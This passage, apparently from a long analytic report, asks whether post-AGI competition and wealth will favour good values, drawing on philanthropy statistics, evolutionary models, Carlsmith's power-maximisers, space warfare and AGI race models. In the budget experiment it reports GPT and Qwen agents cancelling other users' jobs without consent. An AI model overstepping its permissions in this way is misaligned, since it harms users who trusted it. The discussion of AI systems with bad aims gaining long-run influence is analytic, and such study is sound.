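The second row combines figures from two Altrata reports. *UHNW philanthropy hits $250 billion, as ultra-wealthy fill public funding gaps* (Spear's, 2026) gives the donation figures, and *Ultra High Net Worth Donors Hit Record High, Expanding Major-Gift Prospects* (NonProfit PRO, 2026) gives the wealth figures. The last row comes from an analysis by the economist Gabriel Zucman, which Business Insider reported.

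The last three rows are weak evidence that richer groups give somewhat more, because the years and methods differ and Zucman's figure is an average of ten people's percentages. Of those ten, only Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Michael Bloomberg gave more than 1% of their wealth that year, and three gave 0.0%.

Very rich people vary widely in how much they give away. Of the 383 people Forbes could score, 177 had given away less than 1% of their fortunes and 138 had given between 1% and 5%. Only 13 had given 20% or more, including the investor George Soros, who had given 74%. *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026) reports that Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, gave about $7 billion in 2025, roughly a third of the value of all very large gifts in the United States. So the abundance argument seems wrong about most very rich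 people, though it describes a few of them quite well.

Changes over time are a better test, because the argument is about what people do with additional money. The wealth of the Forbes 400 grew by $1.4 trillion in the year to September 2026, and they gave $47 billion, about 3% of that gain. The share of their fortunes they had given away over their lifetimes fell from 5% in 2024 to 4.6% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026. In the simple model without monuments, nearly all of the extra money should have gone to altruism.

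One year of data is limited evidence. Much of the gain came from rising share prices, and gifts may follow later. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out billions held in donors' own foundations, whose public accounts are often a year or two late. Some people give privately. Very generous people may also give away enough to drop off the list. None of these surveys isolates the effect of wealth on a person, because people who become very rich may have been unusual to begin with.

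The figures support half of the abundance argument. People whose fortunes grow by a fifth in a year can't be spending most of their money on comforts, so the desire for comforts does seem to run out. But they mostly keep the rest. Some may be saving to give more later, as Christiano's patient altruists would, while others may want the control or rank that comes with owning a large company, and their accounts would look the same in either case.

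### Promises to give

Signed pledges are some evidence of what rich people intend. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Buffett set up with Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates in 2010, promise at least half of their wealth to charity. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, 13 of the 179 living American signers were among the country's 50 largest donors in 2024, and together they gave $9.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that about a quarter of signers had known donations of less than $1 million over ten years.

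The word "known" matters because Fortune also reports that many of the very rich move billions through their own foundations with little publicity. Signers can also fulfill the pledge in their wills, so a living signer who has given little hasn't broken it. Buffett has promised more than 99% of his fortune and has so far given about a third. But a pledge can get harder to keep while a fortune is growing quickly. Someone who started the year with $10 billion, immediately gave away $1 billion and then earned 21% on the rest would end the year with about $10.9 billion.

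### Fortunes made from AI

Money from AI companies is more directly relevant, since some of their owners may be among the post-AGI stakeholders. In January 2026, all seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune 2026). The company went public in November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. That implies that each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

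About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, worth roughly $23 billion, through a programme in which the company adds one or three shares for every share they pledge. Anthropic has put another 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. With the founders' pledges, about 20% of the company's shares are meant for public purposes, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026).

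Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Staff can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. The company itself has promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other causes.

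If Anthropic's founders keep their word, they will be far more generous than most of the Forbes 400, but that wouldn't show that wealth made them generous. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts how two of them, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities could do the most good, so they cared about this before they had much money. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in the same article, thinks AI's new rich may give with more urgency than earlier donors, but says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

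Pledges of this kind also don't fit the simple model. A person with linear altruism and no rival linear wants would keep a fixed amount, such as $25 million, and give away the rest. The Giving Pledge and the Anthropic founders' pledge both commit donors to a fraction of their wealth. Someone who became a million times richer and still gave 80% would keep a fifth of an enormous fortune for other purposes. Buffett's pledge of 99% is closer to the model.

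The staff programme could eventually provide a cleaner test. If Anthropic adds three shares for each one an employee gives, every dollar the employee gives does four dollars' worth of good. In the model above, this lowers the switching point from $25 million to about $1.6 million, so many more employees should give, and give more. If people instead set aside a fixed fraction of their wealth for charity, the match should not change how much they give. Employees on the three-for-one match have been at the company longer and probably own more shares, so a fair comparison would have to allow for both differences.

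A powerful actor could give away a lot of money and still shape the future through its decisions. According to NDTV, Amodei wrote in January that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give up "both their wealth and their power". Under Anthropic's share structure, a founder could sell or give away 98% of their shares and still have an equal say in the bloc that casts just over half of shareholder votes, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic七名创始人身家均超130亿美元 IPO文件揭持股和控制权* (2026).

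Other people with AI fortunes have promised to give away less, or nothing. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company SpaceX, said in October that he would give one of his shares to each child in America in 2027, as the first of many gifts. The United States has roughly 73 million children and Musk held about 6.4 billion shares in June, so the first gift would be about 1% of his shares.

### Whether today's rich are a fair guide

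Warren Buffett has more than $100 billion, which makes him over a million times richer than someone with $100,000. So some people have already experienced much of the increase in wealth that the abundance argument relies on, and most of them haven't started giving nearly everything away. The comparison is less helpful for people billions of times richer, and today's billionaires can't buy most of what such people could.

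That last difference makes the evidence more worrying. A billionaire today can't buy a thousand extra years of life or a galaxy, so after paying for every comfort, they have few selfish uses left for their money. If altruism gets only 5% to 12% of the return under these conditions, it might get less when technology offers better ways to spend money on oneself.

On the other hand, giving money away well is hard work today, because donors have to find good projects, check what they achieve and avoid doing harm. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press, in the article KSL carried, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Someone who cares only slightly about strangers might reasonably not bother. If AI systems did the work, that person might give, so today's figures may understate how much people would give then.

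The figures may also overstate how much of the giving would count as good, because they include any gift to charity, from malaria nets to a new museum wing. Altrata found that environmental and animal causes had gained donors fastest. Christiano's claim about altruists with 1% of resources depends on unusually effective giving. Billionaires already give away more than 1% of their returns, but few donors choose causes for their effectiveness.

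Death may be the largest difference. Many rich people put off deciding what their money is for until they write a will. Gifts left in wills in the United States rose by 17% in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ Americans gave a record*). People who give through a will give up nothing they could have used themselves, so even a weak altruistic preference can decide where the money goes. If medicine stopped people ageing, or digital minds owned the wealth, most owners would never reach that point, and those who meant to give eventually would have no deadline.

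## Whether good values survive competition

Christiano expects selection to favour patient actors and thinks their aims are mostly decent. But patient actors with terrible aims might gain influence even faster, and decent aims might themselves be a handicap.

### Groups that grow at different rates

Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good* tests the argument with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. A group's share of the population rises if the group grows faster than average, and falls if it grows more slowly:

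dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A group can grow by having children or by winning converts. If we count people in proportion to their influence, it can also grow by gaining money and power. A period could be a year or a decade.

Suppose well-meaning people who care about the distant future start as 1% of the population, and everyone else cares mainly about the present. If the well-meaning have a growth rate of 1.5 and the others a rate of 1, the well-meaning make up 11% of the population after 5 periods and 60% after 10.

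A smaller advantage takes much longer to matter. Crawford writes that a 10% advantage takes the group from 1% to 5% in 7 periods, but his equation gives only 2% by then. Reaching 5% would take about 16.5 periods, or an advantage of about 24% to get there in 7. The error doesn't matter in the very long run, because any constant advantage eventually brings a group's share close to 100%, but it could matter a lot if lock-in came early.

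Some patient people are fanatics. Crawford mentions religious extremists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists, who all care a great deal about what the world will be like after they die. He adds one fanatical group that starts at 0.2% of the population and has a growth rate of 1.8.

| Periods | Well-meaning share, no fanatics | Well-meaning share, with fanatics | Fanatics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
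| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 71% |
| 15 | 95% | 5% | 94% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The well-meaning are strongest relative to the fanatics at the start, when they outnumber them five to one. Their share of the population rises steadily for the first eight periods, so they might reasonably think they are winning. It peaks just above 20% after about 8.4 periods, when the fanatics already have half the population. After that, the average growth rate is above 1.5, so the well-meaning share falls even though their numbers keep growing.

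Crawford doesn't think any fanatical group would keep growing faster than the well-meaning forever. His historical examples, such as Nazism and Maoism, spread quickly when people were frightened or wanted a strong group identity, but didn't keep up the pace. An appendix to his paper gives a case that favours Christiano. The well-meaning start with 5% of the population and have a constant growth factor of 1.5 per period. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns having a growth factor of 2, while the other nine have a factor of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the well-meaning, but each one's growth factor averages only 0.92. After one full round of ten periods, the well-meaning have about 95% of the population. Steady growth therefore beats occasional bursts, unless a group can use its burst to seize power permanently.

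The model shows that selection for patience isn't enough to produce a good future. It can't be used to predict who will grow fastest, because the growth rates are inputs and nobody knows how to estimate them centuries ahead. It also puts each person in exactly one group and leaves out bargaining, mergers and fights between groups. Crawford gives reasons on both sides. For example, well-meaning people may cooperate better and are now closer to the forefront of technology, but fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly. He also thinks that people who worry about the distant future will hesitate to take drastic action. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about whether fanatics will win.

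### What has to compete

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith thinks people will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Human values might still do well if AI systems earned money and fought wars on people's behalf.

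That arrangement requires AI systems that do what people want. Such systems may cost more to build, and good aims may be especially hard to specify because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if anyone could give an AI system any aims they liked.

His answer distinguishes two problems. Competition can leave everybody worse off, as in an arms race where both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things. It can also favour bad values over good ones, even if it wastes nothing. Coordination could solve the first problem because both sides want the race to end, but it can't solve the second because the winners have no reason to stop competing.

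### Whether AI agents would coordinate better

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that actors can avoid wasteful races, partly because better technology may make agreements easier to reach and enforce. Experiments with current AI agents offer mixed support for this view.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents on conflicts common in offices, in which several users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. In 77 scenarios, it compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent.

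In the budget test, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, and the budget never covered all the jobs. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and the budget was 100 million. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value on average when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. A coordinator using the same model achieved 64%.

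Greed doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the failures. In large teams, most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group-order test, agents often completed checkout before they had seen a message about what another user wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 46% succeeded without any changes, and 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

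Simple rules or a leader often helped teams match or beat a coordinator. In the clinic test, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. In the budget test, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, though teams of sixteen still did worse.

AI agents can waste most of a shared resource even when their users' aims are only mildly opposed, though much of the waste seems easy to fix. Newer models may also do better. But these fixes require somebody to write rules or appoint a leader, and rival states after AGI might have nobody above them to do it. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents with strongly opposed aims, or about competition that lasts for years.

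AI agents can also fail together because they think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The failure was more a shared misjudgement than a race, since each agent on the crowded road also failed its own user. It suggests that if everyone consults the same few models, a lot could be wasted even where people's interests barely conflict.

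### Burning the stars to get ahead

Settling space could produce a much larger race. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who send out probes called seeds. Each seed lands at a star, builds a colony and launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the star, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. If colonists differ enough in their aims and the process lasts long enough, those who move outward fastest will come to dominate the frontier.

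At the very front of the expansion, each colony launches many seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If two survived on average, some colonists could pull ahead by launching earlier or sending their seeds further, even though they would lose more of them. Others would have to do the same or fall behind, until the average dropped to one.

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson expects that colonists left there would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front rather than stay and build lasting civilisations. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support rapid growth would therefore remain, and a slower wave of settlers with different aims might use them. If that wave started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first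 wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

The argument depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replies that Hanson's colonists settle in short hops, and that probes able to travel much further in each hop would need few generations. For example, crossing 10 billion light years in hops of 10 light years would take a billion generations, but hops of 100 million light years would take a hundred. With so few generations, selection would have far less chance to change what the settlers wanted.

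If all the settlers would rather go slower, they could prevent the waste by agreement. But they would have to agree early, because in Hanson's model selection favors settlers who value staying ahead for its own sake. After enough generations, those settlers would hold the frontier, and they wouldn't want to slow down. A decade later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of settlers' goals depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

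### Copying a rival's strategy

The claim that good values have no built-in disadvantage is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy to win, because an extra mark on the board never hurts.

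Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to AI. The assumption is that whatever an AI system with bad aims might do to gain long-run influence, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. The altruist in his 2013 essay does this by expanding first and making people happy later. In the comments, Christiano described the claim as something to assume for the sake of argument. If it holds, a proposed way of building AI safely might, for example, lead to an acceptable future even though other people build dangerous systems.

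Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected in the same comments that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI system that deferred to its owner's mistakes might lose to one that answered to nobody. Christiano replied that the owner could ask the AI to make money while keeping them in control of it, and the AI could work out the strategy. He was more worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with bad aims because doing so seemed wise at the time, which would give those aims more influence over the future.

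Christiano acknowledges in his essay that some people care less than others about the long run, which might give AI systems with other aims a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, but people devote only a tenth of theirs to shaping the far future while the AI systems devote all of theirs. People then have about 9% of the long-run influence. If both sides grow at the same rate afterwards, people keep that share but never recover the rest.

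A handicap that slows growth is more dangerous, because it compounds. In Crawford's equation, if two groups start with half the population each and one has a growth rate 0.01 lower, the slower group's share falls to 27% after 100 periods and to 0.7% after 500. The kind civilisation in Shulman's race through space avoids this because its handicap is tiny and the race ends when no reachable galaxies are left. So the danger to good values depends partly on how long competition lasts.

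### Rivals who want power for its own sake

Carlsmith's main example of a handicap involves power-maximisers, which he called "locusts" in the talk before regretting the word. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wants happy people or paperclips has a strong reason not to burn it, because they need the galaxy to make those things. A power-maximiser would burn it because it has no other use for the galaxy.

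If one rival wanted happy people and the other wanted paperclips, both could end up with more by agreeing to burn fewer resources. A power-maximiser wouldn't gain from such an agreement, because it would be giving up the power it wants. Copying the power-maximiser helps only up to a point, since an actor that burned everything to keep pace would have nothing left to use. Shulman argues that settlers with good values would burn some resources early on, when a little extra speed lets them claim many more galaxies, and stop as unclaimed territory ran out. That could work if burning brings only modest gains and settlers can hold on to what they have claimed.

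The example is somewhat contrived, as Carlsmith admitted when a questioner suggested that some of these handicaps could just as easily fall on bad actors. He could choose, from all possible values, the ones most likely to beat good ones. Such values very likely exist, but that doesn't mean anyone will hold them. Which values win also depends on the conditions, just as a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land.

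Still, we have some reason to expect rivals like this. Christiano's point about companies outgrowing charities applies to any actor that values growth for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks a steady pressure in this direction may lead actors who begin by wanting power as a means to want it as an end.

### Other ways good values could lose

People with moral constraints may refuse to lie, steal or break promises even to win, so a rival without such scruples has more options. The budget experiment gives a small hint of this. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. But the score measured the value of everyone's completed jobs, so it doesn't show that the agents who interfered did better for their own users.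 In the long run, honest actors may also gain from being trusted.

Some competitive strategies are harmful in themselves. If the most productive workforce consists of miserable digital minds, someone who cares about those minds must either accept a less productive workforce or cause some of the suffering they wanted to prevent. People who value freedom would face a similar choice if tyrannies were more competitive than free societies. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith points out that the political systems tried in that time are a small sample of those that might be possible.

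Good actors may also have to protect vulnerable dependants. Biological humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and they can't easily move to another star. A rival with nobody to protect could put all its resources into growth. It could also threaten the people its opponents cared about.

Tolerating value drift may be a more lasting advantage. Shulman expects machines to preserve their goals by comparing copies and correcting errors, which should work when each probe is a copy of the last. This is less helpful when a civilisation designs a new and much cleverer mind, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with. An actor who cares what its successors value has to test each new design and may reject some of the most capable ones, while an actor who is content with any powerful successor can use them all. The careful actor's handicap will keep compounding if new designs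 keep appearing, but if technology eventually stops improving, careful actors will have time to finish checking.

Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. Crawford thinks fanatical movements often benefit from simple, emotionally powerful ideas, especially in a crisis. Careful moral reasoning is harder to reduce to a slogan. People who stop to ask whether their plan would cause great suffering may also fall behind those who don't, and even a slight delay could lose them a galaxy if whoever reaches it first keeps it.

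These handicaps are plausible, but nobody has measured most of them, and some could be tiny. Good values may have advantages too. Actors who keep their promises and share the gains may find allies more easily, and allies matter in most real contests. The list shows that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in many ways, but not that it will fail badly.

### Whether anyone could conquer a galaxy

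A small disadvantage matters less if settlers can defend what they claim. In a 2026 video, the podcaster Rob Wiblin explained the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of how two civilisations might fight if each had a whole galaxy and had reached the limits of known physics. The attacker's weapons would be lasers, high-speed missiles and invasion fleets.

A laser attack gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. If all of a galaxy's lasers fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so they could destroy it in roughly a thousandth of a second. But an attacker in Andromeda sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit a star, because a star's path is predictable, but a habitat that kept changing course could be almost anywhere by the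 time the beam arrived.

Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. A missile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defenders could have that long to prepare. They would only need to push the missile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.

Invasion fleets have to slow down when they arrive. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains why this adds so much to the mass they must launch. The attackers can't count on equipment at the destination to stop them, so they must carry their braking fuel the whole way. If stopping one tonne of ship takes nine tonnes of fuel, they have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives. Braking also produces a bright exhaust, so the defenders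 can see exactly where to aim.

Wiblin concludes that a civilisation scattered across many moving habitats would be almost impossible to wipe out, and quotes Millidge's comparison with "trying to punch holes in a fog". Attackers would usually use up more resources than they could hope to gain, so a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by not attacking. A power-maximiser, or an attacker who wanted destruction for its own sake, might accept the loss, but it would still have trouble winning.

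One listener objected that the analysis assumes a civilisation billions of years ahead of us will fight with improved versions of today's lasers, rockets and bullets. Another doubt is that a much stronger attacker might overwhelm the defences with numbers. The analysis also applies only to civilisations that have already spread out, whereas humanity still lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

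Someone who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%. On this view, letting power-maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That figure seems right only if power-maximisers start with very little, because a defender's advantage also protects whatever they claim first. If they take everything when attackers have the advantage, and otherwise keep what they reach first, then reaching a tenth of the galaxies first would make the expected loss 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. Reaching half first would make it 60%.

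Defences might not help against some dangers. Physicists think empty space may be able to collapse into a lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One commenter put the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger this at about 40%. If it is possible, even a very small actor could destroy a large part of the universe, or threaten to.

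### What a world of power-maximisers would contain

Carlsmith thinks a world of competing power-maximisers may have some value, though people often assume it would have none because competition would remove anything that didn't help its owner survive. To build spaceships and defeat clever rivals, power-maximisers would probably have to be very intelligent and keep learning. If consciousness comes with any mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough, their world would contain a lot of it. Rivals might also keep changing their strategies, as species do in an ecosystem, which would make the result more varied than a universe of identical paperclips. On MacAskill's saturation view, that variety would add some value.

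Other good things look less secure. Cooperating with equals often helps an actor compete, but kindness to the weak usually doesn't, and it isn't clear why constant competition would make anyone happy. If the minds in this world were conscious and mostly suffered, their consciousness would make it worse. Carlsmith compares the question to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He thinks a world of unlimited competition could be really bad, and that this is likely enough that people shouldn't risk it.

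### The danger in the remedy

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating power-maximisers, or at least to stop power-maximisers from growing. That might require limits on space settlement, reproduction, weapons and perhaps some kinds of research. An authority strong enough to enforce these limits everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted, would itself be frightening. Carlsmith compares it to Cronus, the god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

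Central control might produce a tyranny, or a stagnant monopoly that keeps out new ideas as guilds once kept out competitors, rather than the competent authority with shared values that its supporters tend to picture. Competition might also continue inside the authority. Departments and factions could compete for budgets and influence, and those that wanted power for its own sake might do best.

Whether central control is worth the risk depends on how bad each alternative would be. Suppose unlimited competition would lose 20% of the future's value, and a central authority would prevent this loss unless it became a tyranny. If a tyranny would make the future worthless, control is better only if the chance of tyranny is below 20%. If the tyranny would be as bad as the best future is good, the chance has to be below 10%. If competition would lose 60% instead, those limits rise to 60% and 30%.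 Nobody knows these numbers well enough to settle the matter, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about them.

A narrower ban would be less dangerous. One questioner suggested letting people hold any values as long as nobody created power-maximisers. Carlsmith agreed that the problem gets easier if only a few kinds of values need restraining, but it is hard to decide what counts as a power-maximiser. There are no pure ones today, but many companies and governments pursue growth partly for its own sake, and a rule that covered all of them would be very broad. A civilisation that restrained itself might also be at a disadvantage if it met power-maximising aliens, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

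He concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where power-maximisers are involved, despite the risks. When another questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he didn't disagree.

Democracies can change rules that turn out to be too strict or too weak, but settlers in space might not be able to. If defenders have the advantage, a cruel regime in another galaxy would be as safe from invasion as a kind one, and nobody could rescue its victims. A commenter on the talk therefore argued that even a universe that favours defenders might need very competent government. Any rules meant to bind the settlers would probably have to be in place before the first probes left, when people would know least about which rules they needed.

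## Whether greater capability cures short-sightedness and corner-cutting

AI may soon predict consequences much better than people can. That would help people who had to write rules for space settlement in advance, and it might prevent many other harms that seem to come from not thinking ahead. But people do careless-looking things for different reasons, and better predictions don't remove all of them.

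A factory owner who dumps waste in a river may not know that the waste is poisonous. Or the owner may know, but not mind much because nobody will fall ill for forty years. Or the owner may care a great deal about what happens in forty years, but live upstream, where the waste will only harm other people.

An AI adviser should be able to cure its owner's ignorance if the owner asks and the adviser answers honestly. Some consequences will still be unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a new kind of AI system will behave until somebody builds it.

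Advice does less to reduce the discounting of future harms. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year counts a harm a century away at about a twentieth of its size, and a more accurate estimate of the harm doesn't change that fraction. But people neglect the next century partly because they won't be alive for it, so medicine that stopped ageing would give even selfish people a reason to keep rivers clean.

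Good advice may make things worse if the owner lives upstream of the poison, because the owner could learn from it exactly whom the poison reaches and whether those people can do anything about it. The more powerful the owner is, the more people live downstream.

### How much risk a selfish person should accept

AGI itself may be the largest risk that some people could impose on others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive will die of something anyway. Suppose a person has L₀ years left without AGI and would have L₁ years with it, and a launch has probability p of killing everybody. The launch raises the person's life expectancy if

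(1 − p)L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years. If AGI added only 20 years to that, the formula would allow a risk of up to 33%. If AGI permanently lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, and the formula would allow a risk of up to 97%.

The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a choice between launching AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction and launching it in 70 years with a 1% risk. A 55-year-old with 30 years left to live would not benefit from waiting, because they would die before the safer launch. If AGI would give them another 30 years, launching today would leave their life expectancy unchanged at 30 more years. If it would give them 1,400 years in all, launching today would raise their life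 expectancy to 700 more years.

An impartial actor also counts future generations. Suppose that, without a disaster, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years. That is 10,000 trillion years of life, so each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 100 trillion years. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 4.3 billion would die during a 70-year wait. Even if each of them lost 1,400 years of life, the total would be about 6 trillion years, equal to only 0.06 percentage points of extinction risk.

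| Who decides | Highest risk worth accepting today, if the risk will be 1% in 70 years |
|---|---|
| A 55-year-old who would gain 30 years | 50% |
| A 55-year-old who would have 1,400 years | 98% |
| An impartial actor | 1.06% |

If humanity would last only 10,000 years, the impartial actor's limit would rise to about 7%, which is still far below the others.

Real people are more cautious than the formula implies. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. A typical estimate of risk aversion from health economics implies that doubling a life makes it only about 67% better. This lowers the 55-year-old's two limits to 40% and 94%.

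Discounting makes a bigger difference. If the 55-year-old were neutral about risk but cared 3% less about each successive year, the limits would be 29% and 41%, because the distant centuries would hardly count. So making a selfish person less short-sighted could make them more dangerous, because they would then risk everyone's life for a chance at those centuries. Bostrom finds that the effect reverses if life after AGI would be much better than life now, because an impatient person then wants the improvement sooner.

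Well-informed, self-interested people don't always have reason to hurry. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his scenarios, a self-interested person would therefore want to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. They could wait longer at little personal risk if medicine had already made death rare. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year delay, compared with 0.7% for someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. This kind of haste comes from wanting a longer life, so greater capability may cure it, but only after people's lives have been extended.

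Safety research can also backfire when selfish people decide whether to launch a system. Someone who would accept a 30% risk won't launch a system with a 60% risk, but will if a new technique halves the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction.

A reader of the forum post objected that the main divide is between people who count future generations and people who don't, not between altruists and egoists. This seems right, because Bostrom's calculation covers everyone now alive. A kind person who cared equally about all of them, but not about people who don't exist yet, would accept risks almost as large as an egoist would. Whether that person is gambling with other people's lives depends on whether people who may never exist count.

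In the comments under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that this moral view may be one component of a more plausible view, rather than the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58, so he stands to gain from rushing, but he finds the case for it abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Careful people hesitate

People can change the far future without caring about it. In *Should we expect the future to be good*, Crawford points out that someone with only short-term goals may still reshape institutions to suit themselves, with effects that long outlast them. His example is Donald Trump, whom he regards as a short-term thinker, withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

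People who care about the far future have more reason to hold back, because they give more weight to how large a mistake could be. They also tend to be more aware of how little they can predict, and that they might reject their present values after more thought. Crawford uses this to argue against Christiano's claim that influence will pass to patient actors. If ten people can each take an irreversible step and nine are still thinking about it, the tenth person decides whether it happens.

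AI advice could narrow this gap. A careful person with a reliable forecast would have less reason to hesitate over the facts, though doubts about values would probably remain. Careful people can also act boldly to keep options open, for example by stopping someone else from taking an irreversible step. Crawford's argument is about what each kind of person has reason to do, and he has no data on how often careful people lose out.

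### A race in which everyone knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how actors can cut corners even when they fully know the danger. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

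A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Since each team wins one time in *n*, that cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

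*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. All five would prefer a world in which everyone chose full safety, because each would then have a 20% chance of building a working AI instead of 8%. But a team that chose full safety alone would mostly hand the race to the others.

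Adding teams makes this worse because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the disaster it would cause by winning. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
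| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

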